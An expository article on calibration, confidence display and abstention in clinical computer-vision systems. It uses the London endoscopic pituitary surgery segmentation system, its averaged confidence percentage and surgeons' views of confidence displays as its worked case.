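# Calibrated uncertainty and abstention in clinical computer-vision displays

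## What a confidence value claims and how calibration is measured

Clinical computer-vision systems analyse images from surgical cameras, endoscopes or retinal cameras and display a result, such as an outline around an artery or an assessment of a polyp, often while the clinician is still working. Some also display a confidence value, usually a percentage, which represents the chance that the result is right. A system is calibrated if its confidence values match how often its results are right, so about 80% of the results it marks 80% should be correct. A system can also abstain by deliberately giving no result for a particular image. Statisticians worked on calibration long before neural networks existed. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counts 82 major ways of measuring it.

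### The target event

Suppose a surgeon sees an outlined structure on the monitor with "90%" beside it. One pituitary surgery system from London displays a percentage like this for the sella, the bony hollow in which the pituitary gland sits. The number could be the chance that the structure is in the picture at all, that a given pixel inside the outline belongs to the structure, or that the whole outline is close enough to one an expert would draw. It could also be the average of the network's raw scores inside the outline, which is not in itself a probability, or the system's accuracy in a past trial, which would be the same for every patient.

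The target event is the exact statement whose truth the confidence value should predict, such as "this pixel is carotid artery". Nobody can check the confidence value until the developer has written that statement down, because checking means counting how often the statement was true. The count also needs a reference standard, which is the judgement or test used to decide whether an output was right, such as a pathology report, one surgeon's outline or a panel's vote. A confidence value of 90% can be accurate for one target event and reference standard but badly wrong if either changes.

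Displays that outline anatomy rely on segmentation, in which the network assigns every pixel to a structure. Researchers grade the outlines with precision, the share of the marked pixels that really belong to the structure, and recall, the share of the structure's pixels that the system marked. The Dice score combines the two:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP is the number of pixels marked correctly, FP the number marked wrongly and FN the number missed. If the reference outline covers 1,000 pixels and the system marks 900, of which 800 lie inside the reference, precision is 0.89, recall 0.80 and Dice 0.84. None of these is a confidence value, because each requires a reference outline that an expert has already drawn. They describe past images and give no information specific to the one on the screen.

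Confidence about pixels does not easily translate into confidence about a structure. Suppose that pixels with a score of 0.9 are carotid artery 90% of the time. The system could be finding the artery in every frame but getting a tenth of the area wrong at the rim, or it could be perfect in nine frames out of ten and colour something else entirely in the tenth. A surgeon about to remove bone would want to know which system is running, but the pixel-level figure is the same for both.

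### From raw score to probability

For each class $k$ (artery, nerve, bone) the network produces a raw number $z_k$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The display usually uses the largest of the network's scores as its confidence value. The scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, but this doesn't guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. To check, the developer runs the network on cases that played no part in its training and counts how many of the answers given with that confidence are correct.

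Neural networks' confidence values are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which drew machine-learning researchers to the problem, compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas LeNet's two figures were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because, once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, further training can still lower the training loss by raising the confidence. Newer networks do not always follow this pattern, and Lane cites later work in which some recent designs, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. Developers therefore have to measure a network's calibration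 error, since they cannot infer it from the network's age.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones, regardless of the score's numerical values, so good discrimination can hide poor calibration. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

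*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC measures discrimination, which depends only on how the model ranks the women, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91. But the probabilities would then be badly calibrated. None could exceed 1%, so no woman would reach the commonly recommended 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

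Conversely, a model that gave all 894 women the same 49% probability of malignancy would be calibrated, because about 49% of the group had malignant tumours, but it would be useless for deciding who needs which operation. The real ADNEX model had a milder fault, which could not be detected from its AUROC of 0.91: 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied.

### Measuring the gap

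A small example illustrates the main measures. A system has produced 200 outputs whose correct answers are known. It assigned a confidence of 0.9 to 100 of them, and 80 of those were right. It assigned 0.6 to the other 100, and 55 were right.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Observed frequency | Gap | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
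| 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| All | 200 | 135 | 0.675 | 0.075 (ECE) | 0.21 (Brier score) |

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. If a system is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. The points here, (0.9, 0.80) and (0.6, 0.55), both fall below it, which indicates overconfidence. Real systems produce a continuum of scores, so the analyst sorts the outputs into bins, often ten of equal width, and plots one point per bin.

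The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap over the $M$ bins, weighted by the number of outputs $n_b$ in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

In this formula, $N$ is the total number of outputs, $\text{acc}_b$ is the observed frequency in bin $b$, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average stated confidence in that bin. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, which means that stated confidence differs from observed frequency by 7.5 percentage points on average.

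The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

In the Brier score, a right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the first group averages 0.17. The second group averages 0.25, and the whole set averages 0.21. Lower scores are better. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, gives a version for several classes that runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so anyone comparing Brier scores across papers has to check which version each one used.

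The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and in the example calibration barely affects it. If the system had stated exactly 0.80 and 0.55, the score would have dropped only from 0.21 to about 0.204. A system that stated 0.675 for every output would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.219, barely worse than the original, although its confidence values would not distinguish good outputs from bad ones. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) therefore restricts the Brier score to relative comparisons of calibration. The score also depends on how common the event is. A model that assigns every case the overall frequency scores 0.25 when half the cases are positive and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is, so a low Brier score for a rare finding may be weak evidence that the model is good.

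All these figures can be computed for the top class only. This is the most common practice, and Lane calls it top-label calibration. It leaves the probabilities of the other classes unchecked. A network may label a pixel fat at 0.7 while giving artery 0.3, and a surgeon about to cut would care about the 0.3. Class-wise calibration checks the probabilities of each class separately.

### Coverage and selective error

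A system can also use confidence values to select which outputs to display. If the display in the example shows only the outputs at 0.9, coverage, the share of inputs for which the system gives a result, is 50%. Selective error, the error rate among the results shown, is 20%. If the display shows all 200 outputs, 65 are wrong, an error rate of 32.5%. Researchers vary the confidence threshold to measure how error changes with coverage, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does so pixel by pixel for biomedical segmentation.

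A system can easily achieve low selective error by showing almost nothing. Konuk, Welch and colleagues point out in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that a curve of error against coverage makes permanent abstention look optimal, because the curve leaves out what happens to the withheld cases.

Withholding results below a confidence threshold depends on how the confidence values rank the outputs, and the ranking can be excellent even when the values are poorly calibrated. Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, tested a pretrained network on brain tumour scans from 126 patients. Its uncertainty ranked wrong voxels (pixels in three dimensions) above right ones with an AUROC of 0.977, yet its ECE was between 0.138 and 0.232 in the three tumour regions, with confidence too low in each. Such a network could work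 well for selecting scans to review, but its percentages would mislead anyone who took them literally. In the worked example, confidence is too high instead. A surgeon who sees 90% on every result still on the screen expects one in ten to be wrong, but two in ten are.

### Where ECE misleads

The first problem with ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If 70 of the outputs at 0.6 had been right instead of 55, separate bins would show a gap of 0.10 in each group, with confidence too low in one and too high in the other, and ECE would be 0.10. In a single bin holding all 200 outputs, the average confidence and the observed frequency would both be 0.75, so ECE would be zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning can hide calibration error but cannot add to it. Narrower bins hide less, but each holds fewer cases, so its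 observed frequency is noisier. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, in a language model whose stated confidence clustered on a few values. A clinical display that rounds its percentages may well have the same problem. A better formula would not remove the difficulty altogether, because according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can estimate a close relative of ECE, based on squared gaps, with guaranteed accuracy unless the analyst makes assumptions about the data.

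Small samples make calibration estimates uncertain. With 80 right out of 100, a 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 71% to 87%. This excludes 90%, so the first group is probably overconfident. The interval for 55 out of 100 runs from 45% to 64% and includes 60%, so the second group may be calibrated. With 8 right out of 10, the interval would run from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to show whether a confidence of 90% is too high. Lane describes bootstrapping as one way to attach such a margin to ECE. The analyst draws many new datasets from the original with replacement, recomputes ECE for each, and looks at the spread. In surgical video, the analyst should resample whole operations rather than single frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ten thousand frames from five patients therefore hold far less information than ten thousand independent frames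 would.

Errors can also cancel between groups of cases. If half of the 100 outputs at 0.9 came from clear views, with 48 of 50 right, and half from smoky ones, with 32 of 50 right, the total would still be 80 and ECE would not change. But the system would be right 96% of the time in clear views and 64% in smoke, so a confidence of 90% would be too low for the clear views and too high for the smoky ones. Only separate tests under smoke, blood and other visual conditions can reveal this.

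Segmentation has an extreme form of the same problem because most pixels are easy background. Suppose that background fills 95% of an image, with a gap of 0.01 between confidence and frequency, and that a lesion fills the other 5%, with a gap of 0.20. If the two fall into separate bins, ECE over the whole image is about 0.02, which hides the much larger gap in the lesion. This is a good reason to compute ECE on the lesion pixels alone as well as over whole images, as *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (Alsaid, Shrestha and Abbas, 2026) does. Wong and colleagues left out most of the background for the same reason, since 98.5% of their voxels had a predicted probability below 0.05. *CARD* (2026), a study of MRI segmentation, computes ECE with ten bins inside a region that extends slightly beyond the reference outline.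 *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) instead gives every bin equal weight, however few voxels it holds. An ECE for a segmentation system means little unless the paper also states which part of the image it covers.

Current guidance favours calibration plots over summary numbers. Van Calster and colleagues, whose guidance was published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), call calibration plots with confidence intervals the key tool. Some recent studies come close to this recommendation. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models*, on breast cancer detection, reports reliability diagrams alongside ECE with ten bins. But *Artificial-Intelligence-Based Radiologic, Histopathologic, and Molecular Models*, a systematic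 review on salivary gland tumours, found calibration curves and Brier scores in only one included study.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

The commonest repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks. It divides every logit by one constant, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. The developer picks the value of $T$ that makes the correct answers in a held-out set of labelled cases most probable, without changing the network. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy do too. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the procedure cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

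If each output in the worked example is a choice between two classes, a temperature of 1.6 lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.80 and one of 0.6 to 0.56. ECE falls from 0.075 to about 0.008. But the outputs keep their order, so showing only the upper group still gives 50% coverage and 20% selective error. Scaling improved calibration without making confidence any better at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones.

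A single temperature cannot fix the smoke problem either, because the corrected value of 0.80 is too low for the clear views and too high for the smoky ones. Alsaid and colleagues fitted separate temperatures for the boundary, the inside of the lesion and the background, which reduced whole-image ECE from 0.0201 to 0.0095 without changing the outlines. Their evidence is thin because they used only 117 test images and trained each model once.

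The main limit of temperature scaling is its assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that the cases used for fitting and the cases met later come from the same distribution. A new hospital or camera can break this assumption. Even without such a change, temperature scaling may not improve calibration. In the ovarian ultrasound data of Konuk and colleagues, with 277 patients for fitting and 278 for testing, ECE was slightly higher with temperature scaling (0.053) than without it (0.047), though a difference that small may be noise.

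### Three reasons for doubt

Calibration describes a population of outputs. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of work on Alzheimer's disease, distinguishes it from uncertainty about an individual prediction. A score of 0.6 for a single image can have quite different causes.

A model's prediction may be uncertain because the image lacks the necessary information. If blood covers an artery, for example, no amount of training will show the model where its edge is. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and cleaning the lens may help. The scene may also be unlike the training data because the anatomy is rare or the camera is new. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training examples of similar scenes would reduce it, but during an operation the surgeon is wiser to set the display aside. Finally, experts may disagree. Two experienced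 surgeons may draw a boundary in different places even when the image is sharp and the anatomy ordinary, and a colleague's opinion is then worth having.

The surgeon cannot tell from a single softmax score which of these applies, since all of them affect the same number. An unfamiliar scene may not lower the score at all. Lane cites work that attributes overconfidence on inputs far from the training data to the rectified linear unit, a simple function used in most modern networks. A display could show 95% over anatomy that was not in the network's training data.

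Running the network several times with small random changes partly separates ambiguity in the image from gaps in the model's knowledge. Wong and colleagues made 20 passes per scan, switching off a different random set of internal channels in each. Two pixels can both have an average score of 0.5, one because every pass gives 0.5 and the other because ten passes give 0.95 and ten give 0.05. The entropy of the average score, a measure of spread, is 0.69 for both pixels, the maximum for two classes. The average entropy of the individual passes is 0.69 for the first pixel and 0.20 for the second. Wong and colleagues interpret this second quantity as ambiguity in the image, and the difference between the two entropies (0 for the first pixel, 0.49 for the second) as a gap in the model's knowledge. Konuk and colleagues caution that this split holds only under strong assumptions.

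That scheme does not represent disagreement among experts separately, and the usual way of preparing data can erase it. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset in which one cluster of cases split the annotators 70 to 30. A majority vote gives every case in the cluster the same label, so temperature scaling fitted to the votes raised confidence and the system overstated how far annotators agreed. ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the votes, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the labels that individual annotators would give.

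The effect also appears with real annotators. On a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each, fitting the temperature to majority votes gave an ECE of 4.29% against individual labels, while fitting it to the full spread of labels gave 1.51%. Tao and colleagues found the same pattern for skin lesions, but with simulated dermatologists, so the size of the effect in clinical images is still uncertain. Fitting the temperature to a single randomly chosen label per photograph gave 1.53%, almost as good as using all 51, so a clinical team can use this method if it stores its experts' individual labels as well as the vote.

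## A percentage beside the anatomy: the London pituitary surgery system

The pea-sized pituitary gland sits in the sella, at the base of the brain. Surgeons usually reach a tumour there through the nose. They pass an endoscope up to the sphenoid bone, open the part covering the sella and remove the tumour behind it. A carotid artery runs on each side, and the optic nerves pass close by. Mao, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *PitSurgRT* that these structures lie behind the bone, so the surgeon must infer their positions from the imprints they leave on its surface. According to University College London (UCL), quoted in The National's *UCL surgeons pioneer AI-aided brain tumour operation* (2026), a small slip could cause blindness, a stroke or death.

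For this step, surgeons already have image guidance, which matches a tracked pointer to a scan taken before the operation, and a Doppler probe, which detects blood flow. A group at UCL and the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery has added software that outlines the anatomy on the live video. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) reports its first use in patients. The researchers planned for six patients and enrolled eight. The system worked in six operations, but in the other two, both on the same day, its computer failed to start properly. A preprint of the same study, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, reports six patients and four successful operations.

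The outlines appeared on a secondary monitor, and the main surgical display did not change. Because the surgery is risky, the group introduced the system as a training tool and not as a basis for decisions. The surgical team switched the outlines on with a foot pedal just before opening the bone or the membrane beneath it. A second pedal added a percentage next to the structure's name, such as "Sella: 92%".

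### How the system computes the percentage

For every pixel, the network produces a probability for each structure. The system takes the pixels it has classified as sella and averages their sella probabilities, then does the same for the carotids:

$$c_S = \frac{1}{|R_S|}\sum_{i \in R_S} p_{i,S}$$

Here $R_S$ is the set of pixels the system has assigned to structure $S$, and $p_{i,S}$ is the probability the network gives for $S$ at pixel $i$. The system repeats the calculation 24 times a second and smooths the result over time so the number doesn't flicker. Khan and colleagues say they intended the score to indicate the model's confidence in the displayed segmentation, not to measure its accuracy directly.

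That is a fair warning, but it doesn't identify the event to which the percentage applies. The nearest candidate is that a pixel picked at random from inside the outline belongs to the sella. If the pixel probabilities were calibrated, their average would equal the expected share of pixels inside the outline that belong to the sella. At best, then, the percentage predicts precision but not recall, because the calculation excludes pixels outside the outline.

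Averaging can also dilute the most important error. The sella is where the surgeon can safely enter, so an outline that spills over a carotid artery is dangerous. Suppose the outline contains 900 pixels that really are sella, each with a probability of 0.95, and 100 pixels over the artery, each with a probability of 0.60. The average is 0.915, so the display would read 92%, compared with 95% without the spill.

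The range of the number may also mislead. If a system marks a pixel only when its probability of being carotid exceeds 0.5, the average over the marked pixels is always above 50%. A surgeon might take a reading of 60% for moderate confidence, when it would be close to the lowest possible. If the system marks no pixels as carotid, it has nothing to average, so the surgeon sees no outline and no number, even though the artery may be in view.

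### A carotid artery at 85%

The group used 2,157 video frames from 110 patients, training its model on 97 patients and testing it on the other 13. Two neurosurgical residents outlined the structures, and an attending surgeon spot-checked their work. For the sella, precision was 84.7%, recall 88.0% and Dice 86.4%. For the carotid arteries, precision was 54.3%, recall 13.6% and Dice 21.8%. The model missed most of the carotid area, and nearly half of what it marked as carotid was something else.

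In an invented frame with almost the same error rates, the carotid covers 1,000 pixels. The model marks 136 of them, plus 114 pixels of other tissue, and its average probability over the 250 marked pixels is 0.85. Khan and colleagues do not report the actual probabilities, so this figure is also invented. The display would read "Carotid: 85%", although only about 54% of the marked pixels are right and 864 carotid pixels are unmarked.

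Temperature scaling or another recalibration method could bring the number down to 54%. The number would then be accurate for the marked pixels, but the surgeon would still learn nothing about the 864 others. The number can also rise as the outline gets worse. Suppose that 100 of the 250 marked pixels have a probability of 0.97 and the other 150 have 0.77, which gives the same average of 0.85. A model that marked only the first 100 would display 97%, although it had found at most a tenth of the artery.

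These test results are for an earlier version of the model than the one the surgeons used. After the test, the group retrained it on all 110 patients, including the 13 test patients, and kept adding each new trial patient to the training data. That makes sense when data are scarce, and the first operation showed only the sella in any case, but it means there are no held-out figures for the retrained versions. More data may well help with the carotids. *F2PASeg* (2025), which used 7,845 images from 120 pituitary operations, reports a mean Dice of 86.35% and a notable improvement for the carotids, though on different images.

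### Smoothing when the view suddenly worsens

Without smoothing, the percentage could change every 42 milliseconds, too fast to read. Smoothing makes it legible by mixing old frames into the current value, so the number lags behind the image. Khan and colleagues do not give their smoothing rule. A common one keeps most of the previous value and adds a little of the new one:

$$s_t = 0.95\,s_{t-1} + 0.05\,c_t$$

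In this formula, $s_t$ is the value on the display at frame $t$ and $c_t$ is the new average. If blood covered the view and $c_t$ dropped from 0.92 to 0.55 within one frame, the display would still read 75% after half a second, 66% after one second and 58% after two. For about the first half-second, the surgeon would see an outline drawn on the bloody view beside a percentage based mostly on earlier, clear frames. The system's processing time of 50 to 100 milliseconds per frame adds slightly to the delay.

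Smoothing also removes information. If a carotid outline appears and disappears from frame to frame, the model's prediction is uncertain, even if each frame has a high average. A developer could let the number fall immediately but rise slowly, which would keep it readable without delaying warnings of low confidence. Whichever rule the developer chooses, validation has to use the smoothed number, because that is what the surgeon sees.

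None of this helps if the raw probabilities stay high when the view deteriorates. In that case the number has no drop to delay.

### What happened in the six operations

The group reviewed the outlines after each operation and changed the model between operating days. In the first case, the sella outline extended over a carotid artery. In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024) had called this the more dangerous kind of error because a surgeon might mistake the artery for sella and cut into it. In the fourth case, the first with carotid outlines, the system marked only the centre of the bulge that the artery makes in the bone. With this kind of error, an average over marked pixels may be high even though most of the artery is unmarked.

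The fifth and sixth patients had surgery on the same day with the same version of the model. The reviewers rated the sella and carotid outlines satisfactory in one patient and only partly correct in the other, who had already had two pituitary operations. In the seventh case only the sella was visible, and its outline was accurate at the centre despite distorted anatomy. In the eighth, the carotid outlines were more accurate and steadier than on the previous operating day. Across the series, instruments entering the view distorted the overlay, and the carotid outlines sometimes changed from frame to frame despite smoothing.

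Khan and colleagues do not report the percentage displayed at each of these moments. If it dropped when an instrument bent the outline, or when the sella spread over the artery, it would have some value as a warning even if poorly calibrated. The paper gives no calibration results, such as a reliability diagram, ECE or Brier score. It also does not describe a threshold for hiding an outline, or a message that the system cannot identify a structure. Khan and colleagues leave the relation between confidence values and surgeons' trust to later studies.

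The safety findings were reassuring but limited. The reviewers did not see the system significantly distract the operating surgeon, and no patient had a complication related to it. But the study covered one surgical team at one hospital, and no version of the model ran in more than two operations. Two patients would be far too few to calibrate a version, even if the group had saved every percentage.

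The trial's next stage could test whether the displayed percentages are calibrated. About 20 to 30 more cases are planned, according to a copy of the trial's registration published by Syfrah (2026). The listed outcomes include the accuracy, volatility and latency of the output, but not calibration. To measure it, the group would first have to decide what counts as a right answer. It could then keep one version of the system fixed for a run of patients and store each displayed percentage with its frame, so that experts could outline the structures afterwards and count how often the system was right.

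### Choosing a target event for an outline

The invented carotid frame gives different answers depending on the target event.

| Target event | Result in the invented frame | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| This marked pixel is carotid | True for 54% of marked pixels | Carotid outside the outline |
| The outline's Dice score is at least 0.70 | False, Dice is 0.22 | Where the errors lie |
| The drawn edge is within 1 mm of the true edge | Depends on the shapes, not only the pixel counts | Structures with no outline at all |
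| No carotid lies in unmarked tissue | False, 864 pixels are unmarked | Other tissue wrongly marked as carotid |

The pixel event is the easiest to check and the closest to what the London system already computes. But it concerns single pixels, while the display shows a number beside a whole structure, which the system gets by taking a plain average over pixels. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) criticises earlier research for concentrating on either pixels or whole images and neglecting the step between them.

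A Dice limit applies to the whole outline. The group had no formal threshold for using the system, but it considered a Dice of about 0.70 for the sella a reasonable minimum, so the percentage could naturally be the probability that Dice is at least 0.70. The limit cannot be much stricter. When the group compared annotators on 20 images in its 2024 study, two consultants' sella outlines agreed with a Dice of 0.852, and trainees' outlines with 0.764. If the limit were 0.90, a typical consultant's outline would fail when judged against another consultant's.

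Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024), in *Soft Dice Confidence*, designed a confidence value for this purpose, which gives one number per image and targets Dice rather than single pixels. A simple version replaces the reference outline in the Dice formula with the model's probabilities, so that unmarked pixels count too. If the model gave each of the 864 missed carotid pixels a probability of 0.30, this estimate would be 0.59 for the invented frame, a clear warning compared with 85%. If it gave them 0.01, the estimate would be 0.90, although the real Dice is 0.22. Even a better formula can therefore warn of missed tissue only if the model gives that tissue a high enough probability.

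Another way to work with an overlap limit is to offer several candidate outlines. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) does this and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least one candidate overlaps the true structure well enough. More candidates indicate a harder image, but someone would have to choose between them during an operation.

Distance is closer to how a surgeon thinks when removing bone near an artery, but an endoscope image has no fixed scale. Mao and colleagues estimated about 0.05 mm per pixel from the typical width of the sella, but the true figure changes as the endoscope moves nearer or further away. The distance that counts as correct matters just as much. Their earlier model located the carotids and optic nerves as points, because they considered these structures too small and ill-defined to outline. One of their measures counted a point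 as correct if it fell within 144 pixels of the experts' point, and about 98% did. At 0.05 mm per pixel, 144 pixels is roughly 7 mm, at least half the width of the sella in most patients. A display that gave a 98% probability of being within that distance could be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use to a surgeon who is drilling.

The last event in the table is what a surgeon most needs to know about an artery, but it is almost never strictly true, because even a good outline misses a few pixels at the edge. Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, use a more workable claim, that the outline plus a margin contains at least a stated share of the structure. For each image in a labelled calibration set, they widen the predicted outline step by step until it contains, say, 99% of the true structure, and record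 the number of steps. To make the claim hold for 90% of new images, the developer sets the margin to a number of steps that was enough for slightly more than 90% of the calibration images. The method needs only the outlines, not the network's probabilities.

On colonoscopy images of polyps, the margins met their coverage targets about as often as intended, but the area they added varied greatly with the target. A margin that captured 90% of the polyp in 90% of images enlarged the marked area by about a quarter on average. Capturing 99% of the polyp in 95% of images required more than four times the original area. With a carotid recall like that in the London test, the margin might well cover the sella too, leaving the surgeon no area marked as safe to enter. A margin that wide would at least accurately show how uncertain the carotid's location was. The method also fails when the model marks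 no carotid, because there is no outline to widen.

The guarantee holds on average over images like those in the calibration set, so it may fail more often in patients with unusual anatomy. It also requires enough independent cases. With one frame per patient, a 90% guarantee based on 13 patients would need a margin wide enough to cover the worst of the 13 cases, and a 95% guarantee would need at least 19 patients.

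For the sella, by contrast, the dangerous error is marking too much. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that shrinks an outline until, with a chosen probability for each image, the share of false pixels inside it is below a limit such as 5%. A pituitary display could therefore shrink the sella outline and widen the carotid outlines, with the confidence value for each structure referring to a different event. This seems more useful than printing the same kind of average beside both.

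All these events share a weakness in the reference standard, because the residents outlined the carotids from video and the arteries lie behind bone. A confidence value calibrated against those outlines would predict where the annotators would draw the artery, which may not be where it is. Surgeons routinely use image guidance and Doppler at the same steps of the operation, and those readings could provide a more independent check.

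### The trial in simulated surgery

Before using the system in patients, the group tested it in a randomised crossover trial, reported in *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*. Nineteen neurosurgeons, 15 of them trainees, removed a simulated tumour once with the system and once without it, at least two weeks apart. Their average technical score was 19.79 with the system and 17.32 without it (p = 0.027). The trainees' score rose from 16.60 to 19.20 with the system, while the four experts' scores were high and changed little. The surgeons' self-rated workload also rose, from 22.26 to 26.42 (p = 0.014).

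The trial compared the whole system with no system, so it cannot show what the percentage contributed. The outlines alone could account for the better scores. When Khan and colleagues (2024) showed 24 students and doctors a predicted sella outline on still images, the average Dice score of the participants' own outlines rose from 70.7% to 77.5%. The extra workload could come from reading the percentage, using the pedals or looking at another image. A third arm, with outlines but no percentage, would separate these effects. Such a trial would also need some frames with a high percentage and a wrong outline, where a misleading number does most harm. The group has surveyed surgeons about what they want from such a display. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, its randomised online study of 70 clinicians, compares a basic design with an enhanced one.

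## What surgeons asked for, and what confidence labels did to their trust

### Five displays on one still image

Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons to compare a percentage with four other ways of showing an AI's confidence. Most worked in the UK or the US, and 32 were consultants or attending surgeons. Each surgeon saw the same still image from a pituitary operation, overlaid with an AI outline, with each of the five displays in random order. They rated each display out of 5 on five statements, including that it shows how accurate the AI prediction is.

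| Display | What it shows | Mean rating | Rating for showing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Colours over the anatomy, from certain to uncertain | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Certainty score | A percentage for each structure | 4.08 | 4.38 |
| Scene similarity score | A percentage for how closely the scene matches the training images | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 | 3.64 |
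| Saliency map | Colours over the regions that mattered most to the model | 3.62 | 3.53 |

The surgeons rated the certainty map and the certainty score significantly above the other three displays, but the difference between these two was not significant (p = 0.50). The same two came top when the surgeons ranked all five displays and a plain outline. Neither the saliency map nor the nearest neighbours ranked significantly above the plain outline.

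The researchers made the displays in PowerPoint and an image editor, choosing numbers and colours that looked plausible, and none of the values came from a model. The surgeons gave the certainty score a mark of 4.38, the highest in the table, for showing how accurate a prediction was, even though the percentage was invented. A badly calibrated percentage would presumably have earned the same mark. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have been satisfied with displays they had misunderstood.

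The lower rating for scene similarity is not a good reason to drop that information. Khan and colleagues point out that a percentage averaged from the model's probabilities reflects how ambiguous the scene is to the model, not how familiar it is. They suggest that similarity displays may be partly redundant because some certainty estimates can reveal unfamiliar scenes. But by their account the average isn't one of those estimates, so it cannot replace a similarity display. The surgeons had reasonable complaints about the similarity score, including that one number for the whole scene was too general.

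### The surgeons' objections

The surgeons' comments were more critical than their ratings. One asked of the certainty score, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" The display gave no cut-off. It would be hard to derive one from the score, because it is an average over the outline and does not show whether the likely errors lie at the edge or over the artery.

Another surgeon worried about anchoring, which means judging a figure against one just seen. This surgeon might accept 80% for one structure if the others scored in the 60s but reject it if they scored in the 90s. Such comparisons are valid only if a given percentage means the same for every structure. In the London test, the model missed far more of the carotids than of the sella, so a score of 80% would not be equally reassuring for both.

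Some surgeons found the certainty map cluttered and said it obstructed the view. Others thought it was the most useful display for surgery, especially at the inner border of the carotid, where the invented certainty was low. The percentages appeared in a separate legend, so surgeons would have to look away from the anatomy to read them. Chest X-ray specialists work under less time pressure, but those in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* also warned against putting too much on the screen, even though they wanted confidence levels.

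Several neurosurgeons asked for a way to combine the number and the map or switch between them. Overall, they considered numbers more practical during an operation and visual displays more useful for teaching afterwards.

### The randomised study of trust

The June 2026 preprint *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* tests whether the design of the display changes how much clinicians trust the AI. The researchers randomised 70 clinicians to a basic interface or an enhanced one, which added labels indicating how reliable each AI outline was. Of these, 64 finished, 31 with the basic version and 33 with the enhanced one. Participants outlined the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using the AI's outline. After each annotation, they rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

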